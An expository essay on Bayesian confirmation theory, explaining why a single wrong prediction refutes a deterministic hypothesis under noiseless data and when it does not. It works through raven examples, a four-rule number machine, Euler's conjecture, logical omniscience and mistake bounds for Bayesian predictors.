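# How one contradiction refutes a deterministic theory under Bayesian updating, and when it does not

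## What are a deterministic hypothesis, noiseless data and a posterior?

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how evidence should change it. Under its rules, a single wrong prediction can take a theory from near certainty to a probability of exactly zero, however many correct predictions it made before. Alamino (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Physical Theories*, showed that this happens whenever a theory that leaves nothing to chance misses even one data point, provided the data contain no error.

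A single failure can refute a deterministic hypothesis while barely changing the forecast for the next trial. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) illustrates this with a process that either succeeds or fails on each trial, starting with no preference among the possible success rates. After 99 successes and one failure, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 100/102, or about 98 percent. It would have been 101/102 if all 100 trials had succeeded. The failure matters much more to the hypothesis that the process always succeeds, because that hypothesis gave failure a probability of zero.

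### Degrees of belief

A probability here measures how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes this degree of belief, or credence, as something like a level of expectation, so a person with a low credence in rain tomorrow will be surprised if it rains. The philosopher Frank Ramsey connected credences with betting. On his account, someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain will bet on it if they stand to win at least as much as they stake.

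Bayesians hold that credences ought to obey the laws of probability, so none may be negative and the credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 1. The best-known argument for this also uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person whose credence is 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. This person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 together and exactly one pays out, so the person loses $5 whatever happens. Critics object that a person who hates gambling may refuse a bet on something they firmly believe. Some logicians instead read the same numbers as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and the encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* cautions against equating support with anyone's confidence.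 The calculations that follow are the same on either reading.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Here, a hypothesis is a claim about the world precise enough to determine the probability of each possible observation. A theory is a general hypothesis. The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before some piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The posterior after one observation is the prior for the next. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true.

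Bayes' theorem connects the three. It starts from the definition of conditional probability, the probability of H given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is not zero.

The same definition with H and E exchanged yields P(H and E) = P(E | H) × P(H). Now suppose that H₁, …, H_N is a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Then P(E) is the sum of P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ) over the whole list, and substitution gives the finite version of the theorem:

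P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(E | H_N) × P(H_N)]

The numerator is the likelihood times the prior. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis on the list and makes the posteriors sum to 1.

Strevens works through an example with three hypotheses about ravens: all ravens are black, any given raven is black with probability 1/2, and no ravens are black. Each has a prior of 1/3. The first raven observed is black. The likelihoods of that observation are 1, 1/2 and 0, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is 1/3 + 1/6 + 0 = 1/2. The all-black hypothesis therefore rises to 2/3, the half-black hypothesis stays at 1/3, and the no-black hypothesis falls to 0. The half-black case also shows why one should distinguish the likelihood, which is the probability of a black raven given the hypothesis (1/2), from the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis given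 a black raven (1/3).

The formula divides by P(E), so at least one hypothesis with a prior above zero must give the observed outcome a non-zero probability. *Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions* (2019) therefore requires that, in any experiment that could falsify a theory, the result that the theory rules out have a non-zero probability if the theory is false.

### Conditionalization: zeroing and rescaling

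Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. It doesn't specify how to change them when evidence arrives. Bayesians add a rule for this called conditionalization, under which a person who learns only E replaces the old probability of H with the old probability of H given E. Strevens stresses that this rule does not follow from the laws of probability, and illustrates this by imagining several people's streams of thought cut up and stitched together at random. If each person's credences obeyed the laws, the combined stream would obey them at every moment, but it would make no sense from one moment to the next.

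The rule sets the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the solar eclipse of 1919, when two British expeditions looked for the bending of starlight by the Sun that Einstein's general relativity implies. The theory cannot be true if starlight does not bend, so three possibilities remain. The credences below are invented for illustration.

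| Possibility | Before | After zeroing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, light bends | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Theory false, light bends anyway | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Theory false, light does not bend | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Observing that light bends removes half of the total credence, so the credence in each of the two remaining possibilities doubles, and credence in the theory rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The ratio between the two stays at 2 to 3, because light bends in both and the observation gives no reason to favour either.

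The raven calculation follows the same procedure, once we split each hypothesis's probability by the colour of the next raven. The all-black hypothesis has its entire 1/3 on black, the half-black hypothesis has 1/6 on black and 1/6 on other colours, and the no-black hypothesis has its entire 1/3 on other colours. Seeing a black raven eliminates the probability on other colours, and rescaling doubles what remains. The all-black hypothesis therefore rises to 2/3, the half-black hypothesis returns to 1/3, and the no-black hypothesis falls to 0.

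### Deterministic hypotheses

The last two raven hypotheses are deterministic. For any given test conditions, a deterministic hypothesis gives probability one to a single outcome and zero to all others. Alamino equivalently defines a theory as deterministic if each of its answers is a probability distribution with zero variance, and as stochastic otherwise.

A deterministic hypothesis amounts to a function f that takes a description x of the test conditions and returns the predicted outcome f(x). *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014), a paper on statistical learning, represents hypotheses this way. For Newton's theory of gravitation, x might consist of earlier measurements of Jupiter's position and the method for taking the next one, and f(x) would be the predicted result of that next measurement.

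Alamino considers a toy universe in which every experiment is a string of binary digits and every result is a single binary digit. With strings of length two, there are four experiments: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A deterministic hypothesis assigns a result to each, so there are sixteen possible hypotheses. One of them, AND, predicts 1 only if both digits are 1. Another, OR, predicts 1 if at least one digit is 1. They agree about 00 and 11 but disagree about 01 and 10.

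A theory with adjustable constants becomes a deterministic hypothesis only when its constants are set, even if its equations contain no element of chance. Alamino's candidates for an unknown mathematical function include "the function is sin x" and "the function is a polynomial of degree 2". The first fixes the value at every point, but the second fixes no values until someone chooses the coefficients, and each choice gives a separate function f. A theory can also be stochastic even if part of it is deterministic. In quantum mechanics, the wave function, the mathematical description of a system's state, evolves deterministically between measurements, but the theory gives only probabilities for the results of measurements, even perfect ones. Alamino therefore counts quantum mechanics as stochastic and Newtonian mechanics as deterministic.

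A hypothesis can be deterministic in this sense whether or not the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) describes causal determinism as roughly the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, applies the word to theories instead, and calls a theory deterministic if and only if its laws, taken as a whole, are deterministic. *Deterministic Theories* (2025) also argues for treating determinism as a formal property of scientific theories rather than a metaphysical doctrine. Bayesian testing requires a still weaker sense, which involves no laws and no account of how one state of the world leads to another. For example, "All ravens are black" is a deterministic hypothesis about the colour of ravens, and a person may hold it while believing that most of nature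 is governed by chance. Conversely, the hypothesis that tossed coins land heads with probability one half is probabilistic, even though someone who knew the exact velocity and trajectory of a tossed coin might be able to calculate how it will land.

### Noiseless data and the Kronecker delta

A prediction concerns what happens, whereas a scientist has only a record of what happened. Let a be the true outcome of a test under conditions x, and let d be the datum, the value that ends up in the record. The hypothesis H gives probabilities for a, and a noise model gives the probability of each possible record for each true outcome. Since nobody sees a directly, Alamino sums over its possible values:

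P(d | x, H) = sum over a of P(d | a, x, H) × P(a | x, H)

Data are noiseless if the record always equals the true outcome. One piece of notation, the Kronecker delta, named after the mathematician Leopold Kronecker, makes the consequence easy to see. It is a function of two values, written δ(u, v), which equals 1 if u and v are the same and 0 if they differ. For noiseless data the first factor in the sum is δ(d, a). For a deterministic hypothesis the second factor is δ(a, f(x)). The product of the two is zero for every a except a = f(x), and what remains of the sum is

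P(d | x, H) = δ(d, f(x)).

The likelihood of a datum is therefore 1 if it matches the prediction and 0 if it does not, however close the prediction was. Suppose experiment 01 in the toy universe gives a 1. AND predicted 0, so the likelihood of this result under AND is δ(1, 0) = 0. OR predicted 1, so the likelihood under OR is δ(1, 1) = 1.

Both deltas are necessary for this. In an example from *Inductive Logic*, a completely accurate detector monitors a single nucleus of plutonium-233, under the hypothesis that such nuclei have a half-life of 20 minutes. The record is perfect, but the hypothesis is not deterministic, and the likelihood of no decay in 40 minutes is 1/4. The same entry describes the reverse case, in which physicists test deterministic theories of gravitation by measuring the twisting force on a quartz fibre with a device that has random errors of a known size. Each theory predicts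 one exact value, but the likelihoods still lie between 0 and 1 because of the measurement errors.

The formula works as it stands only if the possible outcomes are countable, meaning that one could list them, even if the list never ended. Colours, yes-or-no answers and the digits on a display are countable, but points on a continuous scale are not. If a rival hypothesis spreads its probability smoothly over a range of real numbers, it gives probability zero to each exact value, including the one that occurs, so a likelihood of zero would no longer show that hypothesis and datum conflict. Strevens describes the same difficulty for priors, because with a continuum of rival hypotheses the probabilities can sum to 1 only if almost every hypothesis starts at zero. The standard remedy for both is a probability density, which attaches probability to intervals instead of points. Noisy measurements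 on a continuous scale will require one. An instrument that rounds to a fixed number of digits avoids the problem, as long as f(x) is the rounded reading.

### What the set-up takes for granted

The formula δ(d, f(x)) rests on several idealisations, the most obvious being that the data are recorded exactly. Alamino calls the fall of a theory's probability to zero "a very rare case" and attributes it to the assumption of noiseless data. Conditionalization also assumes that an observer who learns E becomes certain of it. In Strevens's account, that certainty comes from perception rather than inference, and observers may not be entitled to it.

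The recorded test conditions must also be correct. If an astronomer wrote down the wrong earlier positions for Jupiter, f will compute its prediction from the wrong inputs. How scientists choose their tests must also not depend on which hypothesis is true. The probability of choosing test x is then the same factor in the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem, so it cancels.

The theorem also needs a list of hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, which real lists seldom do. Strevens admits that the three raven hypotheses leave out most of the options, so he supposes an amateur ornithologist whose probabilities for the three happen to sum to 1. Alamino likewise fixes the number of theories in advance and compares only existing ones. A list with only one theory cannot test it, because Bayes' theorem gives that theory a posterior of 1 whatever the data,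 as long as their likelihood is not zero. When there is only one theory, Alamino advises comparing it with the hypothesis that it is wrong.

Finally, the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, which no human achieves. For a deterministic hypothesis, this amounts to assuming that whoever tests it can work out f(x) correctly. This is easy in the toy universe, but for a planet pulled by several others it takes a long calculation, and an arithmetic mistake would lead the tester to attribute to the theory a prediction that does not follow from it.

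## Why does a single wrong prediction send the posterior to zero?

The posterior of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, so a likelihood of zero makes the posterior zero. If the hypothesis is deterministic and the data are noiseless, one wrong prediction makes the likelihood of the whole data set zero.

Suppose that a scientist runs m tests, under conditions x₁, …, x_m, and records the data d₁, …, d_m. A deterministic hypothesis H with the function f gives probability one to the sequence of outcomes f(x₁), …, f(x_m). Noiseless records copy the outcomes exactly, so H also gives probability one to that sequence of records and zero to every other sequence. Written with Kronecker deltas, the likelihood is

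P(d₁, …, d_m | x₁, …, x_m, H) = δ(d₁, f(x₁)) × δ(d₂, f(x₂)) × … × δ(d_m, f(x_m)).

The product is 1 if every datum matches its prediction, and a single mismatch makes it 0. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | data) = 0 × P(H) / P(data) = 0, provided P(data) is not zero.

*Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, derives the same result for a program that learns a yes-or-no classification from examples. Mitchell considers it an advantage of Bayesian methods that an example can raise or lower a hypothesis's probability by degrees, whereas some other learning algorithms discard a hypothesis at the first inconsistency. This advantage disappears when the rules are deterministic and the examples are error-free, because Bayesian updating then also discards a rule at the first inconsistency.

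### Why the prior, the record and the order make no difference

The prior is multiplied by a likelihood of zero, so the posterior is zero whether the prior was 0.01 or 0.999999. The exception is a prior of exactly 1. All the rivals then have a prior of zero, so P(data) is also zero when H fails, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The posterior is therefore undefined, and Bayes' theorem gives no guidance to someone who was certain of H.

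Each earlier success contributes a factor of 1 to the product, so even a thousand of them cannot compensate for one factor of 0. They may well have made the hypothesis more probable, but that higher probability is just the prior for the next test. Strevens extends the raven example to three black ravens in a row, after which the all-black hypothesis has a probability of 8/9 and the half-black hypothesis 1/9. If the fourth raven is white, the probability of the all-black hypothesis falls to 0. The three black ravens lowered the probability of the half-black hypothesis gradually, to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. A longer run of black ravens would bring it as close to zero as one likes, but never to zero, because the half-black hypothesis gives each black raven a probability of 1/2.

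The order of the data cannot matter either, since a product is the same in any order. Strevens proves this for probabilistic hypotheses too. Someone who has already learned d, and now learns e, should have a new probability for H of

P(H and e | d) / P(e | d) = [P(H and e and d) / P(d)] / [P(e and d) / P(d)] = P(H and e and d) / P(e and d).

Swapping d and e does not change the last expression, so failing its first test damages a theory exactly as much as failing its thousandth.

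### A machine with four possible rules

A hypothetical machine turns a whole number n into another number. Its user is sure that it follows one of four rules, and assigns priors of 0.6 to A, 0.1 to B, 0.2 to C and 0.1 to D. Rule A, the simplest, doubles n. The user enters the numbers 1 to 4 in turn.

| n | Actual output | A: 2n | B: n² + 1 | C: 2ⁿ | D: n² − n + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
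| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 17 | 16 | 14 |

Conditionalizing on each output in turn gives these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After output 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After output 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| After output 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| After output 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four rules predict 2 for n = 1, so that output leaves their probabilities unchanged. The output 4 eliminates B, and dividing the remaining priors by their sum, 0.9, raises A's probability to two thirds. A has now made two correct predictions and is three times as probable as its nearest rival. Then the machine returns 8 where A predicted 6, and A's probability falls from two thirds, its highest value, to zero. C and D both predicted 8, so they keep their ratio of 2 to 1. The output 14 eliminates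 C, which predicted 16, and leaves only D.

If the user had started with n = 4, the output 14 would have eliminated A, B and C at once. The other three outputs would then have changed nothing, and the final row of the table would be the same. That result depends on the user being right that the machine follows one of the four rules. An output of 15 for n = 4 would have contradicted all four, leaving no probability to rescale.

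### What an experiment needs in order to falsify a theory

Entering n = 1 was useless as a test of A, even though A made a definite prediction about it. *Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions*, also by Alamino, states two conditions that together explain why. An experiment can falsify a hypothesis H if it has some possible result R such that

P(R | H) = 0 and P(R | not-H) > 0.

H rules out R, but R might occur if H is false. For example, Newtonian physics implies that certain systems conserve mechanical energy. An unambiguous measurement showing that such a system did not conserve it would show that Newtonian physics is false, but a measurement consistent with conservation would not show that it is true.

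For n = 1, rule A rules out every output except 2, so many possible results R satisfy P(R | H) = 0. But B, C and D rule out the same outputs, so none of those outputs could occur even if A were false. For n = 2, only B disagrees with A. If A is false, B has a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 1/4, so this test had a one in four chance of refuting a false A. For n = 3, all three rivals disagree with A, so the test was certain to refute A if A was false.

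The exact value of P(R | not-H) has no effect on the verdict, as long as it is not zero. To see this, divide Bayes' theorem for H by Bayes' theorem for its negation:

P(H | R) / P(not-H | R) = [P(R | H) / P(R | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)].

If P(R | H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the other numbers are. We can therefore refute H without calculating P(R | not-H). Alamino points out that this calculation would require knowing all the alternatives to H.

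The same ignorance is a serious obstacle when H makes R very improbable but not impossible. Suppose that P(R | H) is 0.01. If R has a probability of 0.5 when H is false, observing R divides the odds on H by 50. If R has a probability of 0.001 when H is false, observing it multiplies the odds on H by 10. So a result that is very improbable under a theory can count heavily against the theory or in its favour, depending on how probable the result is if the theory is false.

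### Modus tollens as a special case

Logicians had a rule for refuting hypotheses long before Bayes. If H implies E, and E is false, then H is false. They call this form of argument modus tollens. *The Quantitative Rules*, a chapter of the physicist Edwin Jaynes's book *Probability Theory*, derives it from the laws of probability. Let K be background knowledge that includes the fact that H implies E. Given K, it is impossible for H to be true and E false, so P(H and not-E | K) = 0. By the definition of conditional probability,

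P(H | not-E, K) = P(H and not-E | K) / P(not-E | K) = 0, provided P(not-E | K) is not zero.

For the machine, H is rule A and E is the statement that entering 3 produces 6. Rule A implies E, and E is false, so rule A is false. This conclusion requires no priors, and the Bayesian calculation only restates it as a posterior of zero for rule A. The priors affect only the posteriors of C and D, about which modus tollens gives no information.

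Jaynes's chapter describes deductive logic as the limit of the rules of probability as a reasoner approaches certainty. Just short of that limit, the weaker version of modus tollens is invalid: "If H is true, E is very probable; E is false; so H is probably false." For example, if the failure of E has probability 0.01 under H and 0.001 under the alternatives, it supports H.

### Theories with adjustable constants

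A theory whose equations contain unspecified constants is a family of deterministic hypotheses, and a wrong prediction by one member does not refute the others. Rules B and D belong to the same family because both have the form n² + bn + c, with b = 0 and c = 1 for B, and b = −1 and c = 2 for D. Let T be the theory that the machine follows some rule of this form, where b is a whole number from −2 to 2 and c is a whole number from 0 to 4. Suppose that, under T, each of the 25 possible settings has probability 1/25.

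The likelihood of the data under T is an average over the settings. Writing θ for a setting and f(x, θ) for what it predicts,

P(data | T) = sum over θ of P(θ | T) × δ(d₁, f(x₁, θ)) × … × δ(d_m, f(x_m, θ)).

For each setting the product of deltas is 1 or 0, so the sum is the share of T's prior probability that belongs to settings with no wrong predictions. The output 2 for n = 1 requires b + c = 1, which holds for four of the 25 settings. The output 4 for n = 2 leaves only b = −1 and c = 2, which is D. That setting also correctly predicts the other two outputs, 8 and 14, so T's likelihood for all four outputs is 1/25, even though 24 of its settings have failed. If the output for n = 3 had been 9, the last setting would have failed too, and T's likelihood would have been zero. The posterior of a theory of this kind falls to zero only when every setting with a positive prior has made at least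 one wrong prediction.

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, calls this average the marginal likelihood, its standard name, and defines it with an integral because most physical constants vary continuously. *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Model Calibration* (2019) likewise expresses exact agreement between a model and its data as a product of deltas, one per data point, and averages this product over the model's parameters.

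Adjustable constants make a theory harder to refute, but they also lower the probability it gives to the observed data. The four outputs had probability 1 under D on its own but only 1/25 under T, because T spread its probability over many sequences that did not occur. Costa describes this as an automatic penalty on theories that fit the data only after someone has tuned them. A theory with enough freedom cannot fail a given set of tests. Some polynomial of degree three or less passes through any four outputs, so if the coefficients can take any value, refuting the claim that the machine follows such a polynomial would require a fifth output.

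Costa also argues that Bayesians should give up the idea of refutation by contradiction. In Costa's view, scientists eliminate a theory because it gives the data a vanishingly small marginal likelihood compared with an alternative, not because an observation contradicts it. This fits Costa's examples, which come from astronomy, where measurements have errors. For noiseless data and deterministic hypotheses, however, the two descriptions coincide, because the marginal likelihood of T is zero exactly when every setting of T contradicts some datum. An alternative must make the data possible, as Alamino's conditions require, but how probable it makes them does not affect whether T is eliminated.

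### Euler's conjecture

Real examples of error-free data are easiest to find in mathematics. In 1778 Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for any n greater than 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. For instance, it should take at least three cubes to make a cube and at least five fifth powers to make a fifth power. We can treat this as a deterministic hypothesis and test it by adding up the nth powers of at least two but fewer than n positive whole numbers, then checking whether the total is itself an nth power. The conjecture predicts that it never is.

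Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, reported a yes. Their paper is two sentences long. A search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its day, had found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Lander and Parkin added that this is the smallest case in which four fifth powers add up to a fifth power, so Euler's conjecture holds for every set of four positive whole numbers whose fifth powers add up to less than 144⁵. There are more than ten million such sets. The conjecture had also stood for 188 years and had Euler's reputation in its favor, but one exception refutes it despite this support.

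The equation refutes Euler's full conjecture, which covers all exponents, and the narrower claim about fifth powers, but it doesn't settle the claims about other exponents. The claim about cubes is true because it is a case of Fermat's last theorem. Noam Elkies found a counterexample for fourth powers in 1986, and the question is still open for sixth powers and above. Someone who had treated the claim for each exponent as a separate hypothesis would have eliminated only the fifth-power claim in 1966, along with the hypothesis that all the claims are true.

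### Logical omniscience

This episode is difficult to explain in Bayesian terms because the equation follows from the rules of arithmetic. An ideal Bayesian, who is certain of every logical truth (philosophers call this logical omniscience), would already have been certain of the equation in 1778 and would have given Euler's conjecture a probability of zero. Conditionalizing on the equation in 1966 would have changed nothing. The same problem arises if the evidence is instead the fact that the CDC 6600 printed certain numbers, which nobody could have deduced from arithmetic alone, because the ideal Bayesian's prior for the conjecture would still have been zero.

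It was reasonable for actual mathematicians to be uncertain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) takes this as a sign that probability theory lacks the tools to handle such uncertainty, because a reasoner whose beliefs respect basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about a logical fact. It proposes a different standard, the logical induction criterion. Roughly, a reasoner meets it if no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

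The difficulty also arises outside mathematics. A physicist may know an observation for years before anyone works out what a theory implies about it. Strevens discusses a case in which the implication favoured the theory. Astronomers measured an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century, decades before Einstein found that general relativity accounts for it. Some Bayesians suggest that in such cases scientists should conditionalize on the discovery that the theory implies the observation. But that implication is a logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian would already be certain of it.

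The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed a partial remedy that relaxes the requirement of omniscience. As *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) explains, the reasoner remains certain of simple tautologies, such as "it will rain or it will not", but may be unsure whether one statement implies another. Garber replaces each statement of the form "A implies B" with a dummy symbol that has no internal structure, so the laws of probability no longer force its credence to be 1. Kenny Easwaran objects that a mathematician who understands every step of her proposed proof can still rationally doubt the result, which Garber's method seems to forbid. The 2022 paper reports that there is no agreed solution.

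However, refuting a hypothesis requires much less than logical omniscience. The posterior is zero because P(H and E) = 0, where E is now the refuting evidence. To assign that probability, a reasoner only has to recognise that H and E cannot both be true. Anyone who understands Euler's conjecture can see that it forbids the equation, even without knowing whether the equation holds. They might start with a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture and 0.05 in the equation. If they then multiplied out the fifth powers and found that the two sides agree, they would become certain of the equation, and their credence in the conjecture would fall to 0.

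## What do surviving theories gain, and how fast does elimination work?

When a test eliminates some hypotheses, rescaling raises the probabilities of the rest. If H predicted the datum D with certainty, then P(D | H) = 1 and Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(H | D) = P(H) / P(D).

A correct prediction multiplies the probability of H by 1/P(D), which is large if D was improbable beforehand. Suppose H has a prior of 0.1. If D had a probability of 0.9 even if H were false, then P(D) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the probability of H rises only to 0.11. If D had a probability of 0.01 without H, then P(D) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and the probability of H rises to 0.92.

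All hypotheses that predicted the data D with certainty get the same multiplier, so the odds between them do not change, as with rules C and D for the number machine.

### Why refutation is immediate and confirmation gradual

After m correct predictions, the same formula gives

P(H | D₁, …, D_m) = P(H) / P(D₁, …, D_m).

Since no probability exceeds 1, the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 can rise at most tenfold, however many of its predictions succeed. Rule D started at 0.1, and the machine's four outputs multiplied its probability by 1, 10/9, 3 and 3, for a total factor of 10. A wrong prediction at any stage would have multiplied its probability by 0.

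The formula also implies that P(D₁, …, D_m) cannot be smaller than P(H), which limits how often the successes of H can be surprising. Suppose each success had a probability of 1/2, given the ones before it. Ten in a row would have a probability of 1/1,024, so a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,000 could have at most nine such successes. After that, anyone using Bayes' theorem must already expect most of what H predicts, and further successes add little.

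Bayes' theorem treats H and its negation alike, because refuting H raises the probability of its negation to 1 in the same step. If AND and OR are the only candidates in Alamino's toy universe, experiment 01 refutes one and establishes the other, so confirmation is as sudden as refutation. Confirmation is gradual when some rivals also allow the observed result. General laws nearly always have such rivals. For example, the negation of "all ravens are black" includes the hypothesis that 99.9 percent are.

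### Half the prior on the law

Strevens's raven example allowed only three proportions of black ravens. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) allow every proportion θ from 0 to 1 and assume that an observer draws ravens at random from an unlimited population. They assign half of the prior probability to θ = 1, the law that all ravens are black, and spread the other half evenly over the whole range.

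For a given θ, the probability that the first n ravens are all black is θⁿ. The average of θⁿ over an even spread is 1/(n + 1). The whole prior therefore gives

P(n black ravens) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)).

The law predicted all n observations with certainty, so its posterior is its prior of 1/2 divided by this number:

P(all ravens are black | n black ravens) = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

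The table below also gives the probability that the next raven is not black. This is 1/(n + 2)² under this prior and 1/(n + 2) if the whole prior is spread evenly.

| Black ravens seen | Probability of the law | Next raven not black | Same, with an even spread only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 1/144 | 1/12 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1/10,404 | 1/102 |
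| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1/1,004,004 | 1/1,002 |

A white raven at any point sends the law to zero. The formula for s black ravens and f others, with n = s + f, makes this explicit:

P(data) = 1/2 × [s! f! / (n + 1)! + δ(s, n)].

The first term in the brackets comes from the even spread, and the second, a Kronecker delta, comes from the law. One white raven makes s smaller than n, so the delta becomes 0. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the observer's probabilities are then the same as if the whole prior had been spread evenly from the start. After 99 black ravens and one white one, the probability that the next is black is therefore 100/102, as in the example from *From Hume to Jaynes*. Seeing the white raven raises the observer's probability that the next raven is not black from 1 in 10,201 to 1 in 51.

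### Why an even spread never confirms the law

Without the extra weight on θ = 1, no number of black ravens would make the law probable. An even spread gives each interval of proportions a probability equal to its length, and a single point has no length. The law's prior is therefore 0, and its posterior stays 0 whatever color the observed ravens are.

One might suspect that the trouble lies in treating the law as a claim about an unobservable proportion. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, therefore also considers the claim that every raven anyone ever observes will be black. Under an even spread, the probability that the next k ravens are all black, after n black ones, is

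[1/(n + k + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1) / (n + k + 1).

For any fixed k, this fraction approaches 1 as n grows. But the law covers all future ravens, and for any fixed n the fraction approaches 0 as k grows.

Assuming that the number of ravens is finite doesn't help much either. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a world with a million ravens, of which someone has observed a thousand, all black. The probability that all the ravens are black is then 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 percent, even though the probability that the next one is black is about 99.9 percent. Scientists accept general laws after examining a much smaller share of the cases than this calculation would require.

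One response is to settle for approximate laws instead of exact ones. If the prior probability is spread evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens, the probability that at least 99 percent of ravens are black is 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ after n black ravens, which is 0.64 for n = 100 and more than 0.9999 for n = 1,000. However, a white raven does not eliminate this approximate law, because the law allows up to 1 percent of ravens to be exceptions. Rathmanner and Hutter also object that someone who gives every exact law a probability of zero is certain that every law has exceptions, which seems unreasonable.

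The other response is to give the law a positive prior, as the half-and-half prior does. Karl Popper argued that every universal law has probability zero, which would rule this out. Proportions such as 1/2 and 1/6 may deserve a positive prior too, since a coin might be exactly fair and a die might land on six exactly one time in six. A prior cannot give every point on a continuous scale a positive probability, so Hutter proposes giving one to every computable number, meaning every number that some program can calculate to any desired precision. These numbers form an infinite list, so their probabilities can sum to 1 but can't all be equal.

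### How many mistakes before the truth takes over

A predictor who starts with the true hypothesis among many false ones can make only a limited number of mistakes. This assumes that every hypothesis is deterministic, each test has a yes-or-no outcome, the data are noiseless, and before each test the predictor chooses the outcome with more total weight among the surviving hypotheses. The weights total 1 at the start and are not rescaled, so their total can only fall as hypotheses are eliminated.

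When the predictor makes a mistake, the heavier side was wrong. Those hypotheses held at least half of the surviving weight, and the datum eliminates them all. After m mistakes, the surviving weight is therefore at most (1/2)^m. The true hypothesis never fails, so its prior w is always part of that weight. Hence

w ≤ (1/2)^m, and so m ≤ log₂(1/w).

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, w is 1/1,024 and the predictor makes at most 10 mistakes. Someone who instead followed one surviving hypothesis until it failed, then switched to another, could make 1,023, because each failure might eliminate only the hypothesis in use. The predictor needs more computation, since it must consult every surviving hypothesis before every test. Computer scientists call the equal-weight version the halving algorithm. *Learning Binary Relations* credits it to Barzdin and Freivald (1972), Angluin (1988), and Littlestone's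 *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988).

The argument also works when there are more than two possible outcomes. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considers a predictor that always chooses the most probable outcome. If this choice is wrong, the outcome that occurred was no more probable than the chosen one, so its probability was at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore still removes at least half of the surviving weight. For the number machine, rule D had a prior of 0.1 and log₂(10) is about 3.3, so the predictor could make at most three mistakes. It would have made two, by following A on the third input and C on the fourth.

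Hutter proves a more general theorem for lists that may be infinite and may include probabilistic hypotheses. It compares the predictor with someone who knows the true probabilities. If this informed person makes E mistakes on average, the predictor's average is at most

E + 2 ln(1/w) + 2√(E × ln(1/w)).

When the truth is deterministic, the informed person makes no mistakes, so E = 0 and the limit is 2 ln(1/w). For w = 1/1,024 this is about 13.9, slightly worse than the limit of 10 from the halving argument. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2003) extends the result to mistakes with unequal losses. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the predictor's total expected loss is finite exactly when the informed person's is.

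Counting mistakes ignores how confident the predictor was. Hutter also shows that, for a deterministic truth with prior probability w, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong outcomes add up to at most ln(1/w) over an infinite series of tests. If p_t is the probability given to the outcome that occurs in test t, the wrong outcomes get 1 − p_t, which is at most −ln p_t. Adding up −ln p_t over all the tests gives −ln P(data), which is at most ln(1/w) because P(data) is at least w. For w = 1/1,024 the total is at most about 6.9, so the predictor must eventually become nearly certain of each correct outcome before it occurs.

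These results limit the number of mistakes, but not the number of tests before the last mistake. A million tests on which all the surviving theories agree eliminate none of them, and the theories may first make different predictions on the next test.

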